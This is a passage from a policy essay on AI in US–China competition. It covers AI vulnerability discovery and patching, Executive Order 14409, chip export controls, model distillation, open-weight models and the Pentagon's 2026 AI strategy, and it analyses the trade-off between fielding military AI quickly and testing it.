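Britain has a similar process whose default is to disclose flaws. China requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, which could give Chinese intelligence time to use a flaw before the developer fixes it.

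The best-known failure of secrecy involved a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly kept secret for more than five years. After hackers stole the agency's tool for exploiting it, the NSA is said to have warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the tool in April. In May, North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. Both the NSA's secrecy and the hospitals' failure to install the patch made the attack possible.

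AI weakens the case for keeping software flaws secret. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders rediscover about 6 percent of the flaws in a secret stockpile each year. At that rate, a flaw has an 83 percent chance of staying secret for three years. If AI raised the rate to 50 percent, that chance would fall to 12.5 percent.

Flaws may be getting rediscovered faster. Anthropic's public list of findings contained two duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 in early November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, a security firm, takes this to mean that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. Some of the increase may be due to Anthropic updating the list in large batches. Faster rediscovery also might not lead governments to disclose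 more flaws, because an agency that expects others to find a flaw soon could hurry to use it.

A board that can discuss a few dozen flaws can't give thousands the same attention. The American government reported disclosing 39 flaws through its process in 2023 and did not publish how many it kept. To handle thousands, the board would need a general rule, and it would matter a great deal whether that rule favored disclosure.

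### Why more searching may help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because invaders go around it, so doubling the defender's budget to complete the wall can more than double its protection. They conclude that in cyberattacks, as in invasions, growing investment on both sides tends to help the attacker at first and the defender later.

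Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side independently has the same chance *p* of finding any one of them. The attacker finds 20*p* flaws on average, and the defender misses a share 1 − *p* of those. The number that only the attacker knows therefore averages

20*p*(1 − *p*)

If each side finds 30 percent of the flaws, the attacker has an average of 4.2 that the defender missed. The average peaks at 5 when each side finds 50 percent. At 90 percent it falls to 1.8, because the defender has found nearly all the flaws.

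In this model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, but in practice a developer has to write a patch and users have to install it. If that happens in time for only a share *f* of the flaws the defender finds, the attacker's average rises to 20*p*(1 − *fp*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if all the defender's finds get patched | If 80 percent get patched | If half get patched |
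|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.0 | 9.9 |

If defenders patch half of what they find, the attacker's total keeps rising as *p* increases. It would peak at *p* = 1/(2*f*), which is above 100 percent whenever *f* is less than half. Below that level of patching, better search tools on both sides only help the attacker.

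A low average doesn't guarantee safety, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Even in the best case in the table, where each side finds 90 percent of the flaws and the defender patches every one it finds, the attacker has an 85 percent chance of holding at least one that the defender missed. One flaw isn't always enough to do serious damage, since a well-built network has several layers of protection.

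Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favor the defender. If both sides used the same model and found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have none left to use once the defender patched them all. But if both found the same 18 of 20 flaws and the defender patched only half of those, the attacker could still use nine. Developers also keep adding flaws as they write new code, which this simple calculation leaves out. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect a decisive gain for defense only if defenders can find the large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

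They think the same pattern could apply to defense against drone swarms but probably not to missile defense, so even if more spending eventually makes software safer, it may not make cities with missile defenses safer.

### The record for 2026

Finding software flaws has become much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in an academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Both sides have clearly moved down the table, but nobody knows what share of the flaws in real software the models can find, so we can't say which row describes the world today.

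Patching has not kept up with the discovery of flaws, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. As of its May 22 update on Glasswing, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, and developers had patched 75. It was still early in the 90 days that the industry customarily allows before publishing a flaw, but some developers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

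By November the figures were in dispute. VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's list, only 217 of them marked "fixed", and called this "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the count with Anthropic's dashboard and found that developers had patched 629 flaws, including some from reports they had never answered. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of the 37,966 findings to developers, who had patched about 12 percent of those. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is neutral.

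The 12 percent is far below the 50 percent at which searching for flaws starts to help defenders. But the figure probably makes patching look worse than it is, because many of the reports were recent and some were wrong or trivial. Developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, according to VulnCheck. The figure also excludes flaws that companies fixed in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Businesses using another Anthropic model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

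AI can both find flaws and patch them, but it is less reliable at patching. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom succeeded. They often blocked one way of exploiting a flaw and left others open, or changed how the program worked. Newer models may do better, and six difficult cases are weak evidence about routine repairs. Still, a patch has to block every way of exploiting a flaw without breaking anything else, while an attacker needs only one way that works.

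Anthropic has a backlog of roughly 30,000 unreported findings, most of which nobody has checked. The backlog is itself a danger, because a thief could use it as a guide to where to look for vulnerabilities. A private company is now making disclosure choices similar to those of the NSA's board, on a much larger scale.

So far, attackers have used few of the flaws that AI found. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) traced 1,061 published flaws to AI in the first half of 2026 and confirmed attacks using 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. The rate for all flaws was about the same, at 1.4 percent, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

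The rate fell even though attackers exploited more flaws than before. The Next Web notes that the number of published flaws grew by 45 percent from the previous six months, while the number of exploited ones grew by 10 percent. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first confirmed use fell from 120 days to 80. These statistics cover only published flaws and attacks that somebody noticed, so they would not include a spy agency's use of a secret flaw if it left no traces.

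Warnings became more urgent in the autumn. On November 3, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. It also said that AI was helping developers find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but added that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

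The FBI also warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted governments, police and other critical sectors around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

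The British findings fit the table's column for slow patching. So many organizations had left old weaknesses open that attackers didn't need Mythos to find new ones, and cheap AI tools let them try more of the old ones in more places. The record so far suggests that AI has helped defenders who can patch quickly, such as browser makers and big companies, and has made defense harder for those who can't.

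### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. The order's most promising part deals with patching. The White House told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate searches so they don't interfere with each other, confirm that flaws are real, rank repairs by urgency and help distribute the patches. CISA also has to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate. These are the organizations most likely to have old weaknesses and least likely to have staff who can fix them.

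The order also requires agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly rules out using this arrangement to require a license for releasing AI.

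The limits of the order reflect the administration's wish to stay ahead of China. According to the New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, in May Trump abandoned a draft that would have required a 90-day review, partly because his adviser David Sacks argued that it would help Chinese competitors. In August, officials told the largest American developers that the government would review their new models, which sounds less voluntary than the order. The reviews exempt open models, including Chinese ones. One executive told the Times that this made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous. Early access therefore covers only some of the models attackers can use, though an exemption is understandable for models the government can't control.

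The NSA's role is harder to defend. The agency tests the models, decides which ones qualify, and may get to use them before the companies whose software they can break. Its expertise makes it an obvious choice for the tests, but the order doesn't require it to report the flaws it finds during those 30 days and doesn't mention the 2017 disclosure process. The order allows conditions on use, so a developer could ask for a reporting requirement if it were willing to press a government that buys its products.

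### Whether early access favors defense

The 20-flaw model shows why giving defenders an AI model first is attractive. If defenders can find 90 percent of the flaws and attackers only 30 percent, and developers patch everything the defenders find, attackers have an average of 0.6 usable flaws. If attackers have the better AI model and the percentages are swapped, the average is 12.6.

The benefit of a head start shrinks when patching lags. If defenders patch half the flaws they find, attackers have 3.3 usable flaws during the head start and 9.9 once they get an equally good model. Open-weight models have been only months behind in cyber capability, so a head start mostly postpones the problem if nobody uses it to patch. Early access still seems worth having, because even a few months let Mozilla fix hundreds of flaws before outsiders could find them the same way.

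There is less agreement on who counts as a defender. Anthropic began with about 50 partners, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced roughly 150 more. In October the company replaced this arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks. Starting with companies such as Microsoft and Apple made sense because their patches protect billions of people, including people in China. But a water company with its own control software can't rely on Microsoft to check that software for flaws. Foreign defenders also depend on American permission. In June the US government briefly cut off their access to Anthropic's newest models.

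The NSA is the most difficult case because it defends American networks and is also one of the world's most capable attackers. Leaving it off a list of approved organizations would leave the Pentagon's systems easier to attack, but including it would also give its offensive operations a head start. Such a list can't separate defense from attack, because one organization can do both.

A condition on what users do with their findings would work better. For example, anyone who got a model early could be required to report every flaw it found in widely used software to that software's developer by a fixed deadline. The NSA could still use the model to protect the Pentagon, but it would have to give up some opportunities for spying. American officials would probably object that China accepts no such limit and would benefit from the patches. That objection is about keeping an advantage, though,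 because patching Chinese systems doesn't weaken American networks.

China would also have trouble verifying that the NSA was obeying the rule. A large number of patches would be some evidence of good faith, but nobody outside the agency could count the flaws it had kept secret.

Other defensive measures avoid the problem because they don't involve searching for flaws. On December 1, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, the NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Anthropic also recommended basic precautions, such as requiring more than a password to log in and keeping good records of network activity. These measures protect a network even against a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and they barely help their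 owner attack anyone else.

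## Export controls as protection and as a means to stay ahead

A software repair protects everyone who installs it, including the Chinese government, but advanced chips come from a few factories, so the United States can try to decide who gets them. It has restricted China's supply since October 2022. Officials have given two reasons: to keep China from building particular weapons and surveillance systems, and to hold back its AI industry as a whole.

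### How the controls work

A company needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to export a controlled chip. For most Chinese buyers, the 2022 rules set a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. The current rules identify controlled chips mainly by total processing performance, which is how many trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

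The rules also cover chips made outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The United States claims authority over such chips because their makers use American software and equipment. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase* notes that every high-end chip in the world has some direct or indirect connection to the United States.

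Withholding chips would achieve little if China could make equally good ones, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts chipmaking equipment too. For processors, BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) applies the controls to Chinese factories that work at 14 or 16 nanometers or below, where smaller numbers mean newer generations of manufacturing. Americans also need a license to help those factories. The United States cannot do all of this alone, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. The Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes how Washington rewarded Japan and the Netherlands with exemptions for adopting controls like its own.

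### Two reasons for the same rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mostly protective reasons for its export controls in 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. But the rule applied to ordinary Chinese companies as well as weapons laboratories. BIS explained that China's merging of civilian and military technology "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses". The difficulty is real, since a chip in a university data center can also run missile simulations, but this reasoning supports denying chips to the whole country as well as its army.

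National security adviser Jake Sullivan had given the other reason three weeks earlier, when he called for the largest possible lead in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (2022). He also claimed that sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could be more than "a preventative tool" and impose costs on adversaries. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) treats the speech as a major change. Before it, the government had mainly asked whether an export had a likely military use or would endanger America's lead in technology with military applications.

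According to the NZ Herald, Sullivan described the policy in October as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few critical technologies. Those few technologies include fast computers, which almost every industry uses.

Even the reasons about weapons were not all defensive. BIS quoted an intelligence assessment that China was building a "more survivable" missile force to secure its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Slowing that work might reduce the harm to Americans in a war, but it might also make Chinese leaders more likely to launch on a false alarm. Chip controls also cannot keep China from having nuclear weapons, since the United States used computers slower than a modern phone to design most of its currently deployed warheads in the 1970s and 1980s.

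The first rule had a large gap because it restricted only chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold China the A800 and H800. DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults BIS for relying too much on the speed of data exchange between chips and for underestimating what developers could do with many weaker chips.

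BIS closed the gap in October 2023, and both reasons for the controls appeared again. BIS said the chips were "critical for military advantage", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, while CNAS (2023) described the aim as keeping as large a lead as possible over China.

### From quotas to sales

In its last week the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Adversaries such as China and Russia could get no chips, 18 allies could buy freely, and about 120 others faced caps. The stated purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving it to countries that accepted security conditions, according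 to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

The Trump administration's chip export policy toward China changed several times in 2025. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 limits. In April the administration required a license to export it to China, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a third rationale for chip policy, besides protection and staying ahead, that favored selling chips over withholding them. He told CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips that Chinese developers would become "addicted"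 to American technology.

In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which scores almost seven times as high as the H20, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect in January with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chips score under 21,000 and have limited memory speed. This includes the H200 but not Nvidia's newer B200. An American laboratory must test the chips, sales must not delay orders from American customers, and China may receive at most half as many of each product as American customers have received.

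BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. The cap serves this relative aim fairly well. Suppose Americans have bought one million H200s and three million newer chips, each three times as fast. Under the cap, China could buy 500,000 H200s, which would equal only 5 percent of the American total but would be far more than anyone needs to design a missile. Sales on this scale are compatible with keeping a lead but hard to reconcile with the weapons rationale of 2022. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that such sales would also help China build better frontier models, by giving it chips it could not otherwise get.

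### Overseas data centers

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. The US government had held for nearly twenty years that providing cloud computing was not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access*. A company in Shanghai could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy.

Withdrawing the diffusion rule caused further confusion. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese companies had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance dated May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said exporters still needed licenses for such sales because that requirement predated the diffusion rule.

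The rental gap stayed open until November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center, "wherever located", that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a license. Exporters also need a license for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company or belongs to one, and the chip supplier meets reporting requirements. The document also formally repealed the diffusion rule.

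Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's analysis, confirms that the rule took effect on November 19 and puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined score of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s, far fewer than the 100,000 or more chips in the clusters that train frontier models. The threshold can also apply to several linked data centers together, so a company can't avoid it just by spreading the work among them. BIS will decide on each application separately, so the rule is not a ban.

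The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that the Commerce Department issued, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen. The arrangement suggests that the administration was divided over how strict the rule should be.

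BIS returned to protective reasons in November, listing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers and social media users, because they don't pose the same threat. The exemption suggests that BIS wasn't trying to damage every Chinese technology company. Yet, as in 2022, the restriction is much wider than the stated military danger. The rule is supposed to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models of any kind, including models for medicine or customer service.

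### Withholding chips or selling them

Advocates of denial argue that China has engineers, data and electricity but too few good chips. Production figures support this. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions, most of them faster. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and his estimate may have been low. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for intermediaries that passed them to Huawei. Huawei's main AI chip uses two dies, so that is enough for about a million chips. Production has probably grown since, but in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still called Chinese chips "many years behind", AsiaOne reported.

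Smuggling weakens efforts to deny China advanced chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle estimate is right, the number of chips smuggled was comparable to Kessler's estimate of Huawei's production the following year. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records.

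The largest recent case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to its former head. An investigation advertised alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* connects those ties to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. At $30,000 a chip, that would be roughly 230,000 chips, though it isn't clear how many of the sales broke the law.

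The rival theory is that the United States gains more by selling. Countries that build on American chips and software would find it expensive to switch, their payments would fund American research, and Washington could threaten to cut them off. Switching is probably difficult, because developers have written AI software for Nvidia's chips for well over a decade, and moving it to Huawei's takes time and introduces errors.

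There is less evidence that the United States can turn this into influence. The government's AI export program had received 78 applications by late August 2026 but had not publicly named any priority packages, according to the Wilson Center. At a June summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI and chip supply chains, 35 countries signed a statement on AI, though signing a statement takes much less commitment than buying a data center.

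The selling theory has done badly in China. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying H20s in 2025, and Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own supply. Lutnick's remark about addiction probably didn't help, since it gave the Chinese government a good reason to refuse the chips. But Chinese companies may also have ordered few H200s because they could rent better chips in Southeast Asia. If so, orders should rise now that BIS has restricted rentals.

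The two theories can coexist if the United States withholds chips from China and sells them to everyone else. The diffusion rule and the November rule are different attempts to do this. The theories conflict in countries such as Malaysia, where the same data center can serve both local and Chinese companies. They also conflict in the long run, because threatening to cut off customers gives them a reason to look for another supplier.

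### Copying a model through its answers

Chip controls don't stop distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers to a very large number of questions. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distill them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so an account with average use could have passed for a busy customer's.

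White House science adviser Michael Kratsios took up the complaint in an April 23 memorandum. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios wrote that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities but sell for less. He also warned that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". That warning is about protection, because a model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack is dangerous whoever is ahead, while the complaint about cheaper copies is about American companies' competitive position.

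The administration planned a modest response. It promised to warn AI companies, let them coordinate their defenses, develop good practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. A strict response would be difficult because the government also wants the world to use American AI. Any customer can ask the AI questions, and identity checks make it less convenient to use.

Distillation can shorten China's delay, but it is less useful for taking the lead, because a developer can copy only answers that an existing model can give. The developer still needs chips to train the new model and run it for customers.

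### Open-weight models

Nobody needs to distill a model whose weights have been released. The diffusion rule would have required licenses to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but it did not restrict published weights, and the November rule deleted the whole category. The AI Action Plan promoted American open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026), the August 2026 strategy does not mention open-weight models, though its list of technologies is not meant to be complete.

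Chinese companies have been more consistent. Michael Schiffer of the Center for American Progress, whom The Next Web cites, found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers have built more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Schiffer argues that export controls can therefore no longer decide who leads in AI.

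That conclusion goes too far, since downloads measure popularity and many popular models are small. The figures are a bigger problem for the selling theory, which aims to get other countries to build on American technology. A Brazilian startup that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips relies on American hardware but a Chinese model, and Washington can't easily make it switch models.

American companies disagree about open models. The Wilson Center reports that Anthropic opposes them as unsafe and that Nvidia leads an alliance supporting them. Each position suits the company's business, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips that can run any model. Banning American open-weight models would leave users with Chinese ones, which are already available. Delaying the release of a model with new and dangerous abilities is easier to defend, since even a few months would give software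 developers time to repair their software.

### Whether the controls have slowed China

A simple model shows how much time a shortage of chips might cost China. Suppose the United States has *R* times as much computing power, and better methods divide the amount needed to match a given model by *g* each year. If both countries use the same methods and spend the same share of their computing power on training, China will match an American model after

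log *R* / log *g*

years. The table gives the result in months.

| American advantage in computing power | Needs fall to 1/3 each year | Needs fall to 1/6 | Needs fall to 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 5 times | 18 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 15 months | 12 months |

Segal's figures for May 2025 put the American advantage at about five to one, which implies a delay of 8 to 18 months. Most measured gaps between closed models and the best open-weight models are shorter. Distillation, smuggling and rented chips probably explain some of the difference, and unreleased American models may make the true gap longer than the measured one. The table also suggests that controls cause a shorter delay when methods improve faster.

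A country with a fifth of the chips can run only about a fifth as many copies of the same model, unless it finds a way to run each copy on fewer chips. The controls therefore probably limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit the quality of its best model. This could matter a great deal if thousands of copies were searching for software flaws or doing AI research, but it matters much less for the small targeting and sonar tools that the Chinese army has mostly been requesting, which need few chips.

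Chinese developers have said the chip shortage hurts. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that government policy and constraints on the industry have pushed Chinese developers toward other kinds of progress. Scarcity can make engineers more efficient, but American engineers can adopt the same methods and run them on more chips.

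China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, long before the American controls of 2022, but the controls gave its effort to build a domestic chip industry more money and, above all, more customers. The third fund, in 2024, had 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two combined. Chinese AI companies that would have bought from Nvidia had to consider Huawei. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) had raised the concern that American restrictions would send revenue to Chinese chipmakers. In September 2023, less than a year after the first rule, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made in China, well past the controls' 14-nanometer threshold.

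The controls have done both. Rhodium Group's *All In* describes the policy as a bet that time favors the United States even while China replaces American technology. The bet looks better for equipment than for chips. Withholding chips creates customers for Huawei, but Huawei has more trouble supplying them when the United States and its allies withhold chipmaking machines. Chinese factories made the 7-nanometer chip with older machines that had to print some layers several times, which raises costs and ruins more chips. China may eventually build the newer machines, but that is much harder than designing a processor.

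### How Beijing sees the controls

China disputes that the controls are defensive. The day after BIS issued the 2022 rules, its foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve American "sci-tech hegemony". China filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization that December. The United States replied that the organization had no authority to judge national security matters.

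China would object to the controls whatever their purpose, so its protests don't establish the American motive. It has also adopted the same methods. In October 2025, also citing national security, it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi reached a truce, China suspended the rule for a year.

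Still, American officials have made the Chinese interpretation easy to believe. Sullivan called for the largest possible lead, and Lutnick hoped Chinese developers would become addicted to American technology. In 2022, BIS said advanced chips would help China design nuclear weapons. Three years later, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China faster chips than those it had been allowed to sell there since 2022, in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. A Chinese official who believed the controls were meant for protection would have found that decision hard to explain.

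## Fielding military AI quickly and making it reliable

A lead in chips and models protects a country only if its armed forces can use them in a fight. A government that fears a rival will want to field new AI first, but finding out whether a system works takes time. A force whose system fails in battle may be worse off than if it had never had the system. An army that relied on Maven to let 20 people do the work of 2,000 would have very few people to choose targets by hand if an enemy corrupted the software.

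Reliability is an absolute aim, because American software works just as well if Chinese software is reliable too. Speed is mostly a relative aim, because its value comes from having a system before the other side does.

### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Hegseth chose speed in the AI strategy that the Pentagon, now also known as the Department of War (2026), issued on January 9. He ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months:

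- *Swarm Forge* pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI.
- *Agent Network* develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
- *Ender's Foundry* builds faster and better combat simulations.
- *Open Arsenal* aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- *Project Grant* concerns deterrence, which it would change from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure". Hegseth did not explain what that means.
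- *GenAI.mil* gives commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million soldiers and civilian staff.
- *Enterprise Agents* automates office work.

Hegseth also told the Pentagon's chief AI office to have the latest models running within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. His list of "blockers" includes slow hiring and contracting, and also testing and certification. He asked for measures of how fast the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not of how often it fails.

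The strategy's most disputed claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend.

### Whether delay is the bigger risk

Hegseth stated this judgment without arguing for it, but the rest of the strategy suggests an argument with four premises:

1. Military AI is a race, and the side that learns faster will win.
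2. Newer models are better, so a force with old ones falls behind.
3. Tests and approvals cause much of the delay.
4. Troops who get a system early will find its faults before they do serious harm.

The war in Ukraine supports the first premise. Each side has repeatedly learned to jam the other's drones, and has responded to jamming of its own with new software, new radios or drones that trail a fiber-optic cable. China is in a hurry too, since many of the PLA's requests for AI had deadlines of three to six months. But Ukrainian units learn quickly because they fight every day and can see whether a drone hit its target. A peacetime army gets such feedback mainly from tests, so cutting tests could make it learn more slowly.

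Newer models are usually better, and after a yearlong test a model would often be out of date by the time it was approved. But a new model can be worse than the old one at a particular task, and staff who had learned to spot the old model's mistakes have to learn to spot the new one's. Thirty days also gives outside researchers little time to find the new model's flaws.

The third premise is partly true. Military offices often repeat one another's security checks before they allow software onto their networks. Hegseth told them to accept each other's approvals more readily, which should save time at little risk. Testing whether a targeting system can tell a barracks from a hospital also takes time, but it is more useful than repeating a security check. The Pentagon reduced its capacity for such testing in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered its independent weapons-testing office to cut its staff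 by about half, to 46 people.

The fourth premise is the weakest. An officer who asks GenAI.mil to summarize a report can notice an error and correct it, but a rare fault in a weapon may not appear until a war. An enemy who discovers the fault first will probably keep it secret until then, as spy agencies do with software flaws.

Software faults can also affect every copy at once. Suppose a base has 100 interceptors, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, about 90 will work. If they all share one fault that has a 10 percent chance of appearing, the average is still 90, but there is a 10 percent chance that none will work. An enemy who knew how to trigger the fault could make all 100 fail.

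Even if all four premises were true, the best choice would depend on what the AI is for. Suppose a month of testing lowers the chance of a serious fault from 10 percent to 2 percent. Testing then prevents, on average, 8 percent of the harm such a fault would do. The units in the table are invented.

| Use | Cost of a month's delay | Harm from a serious fault | Average harm that testing prevents | Better choice |
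|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office writing | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | Field it now |
| Choosing targets, in peacetime | 1 | 500 | 40 | Test first |
| Choosing targets, while losing a war | 60 | 500 | 40 | Field it now |

Hegseth's judgment is therefore reasonable for GenAI.mil and could be right for a weapon in a desperate war, but it is hard to defend for targeting software in peacetime. He told officials to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war", which means using the last row of the table when the second may apply.

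### How military AI has performed

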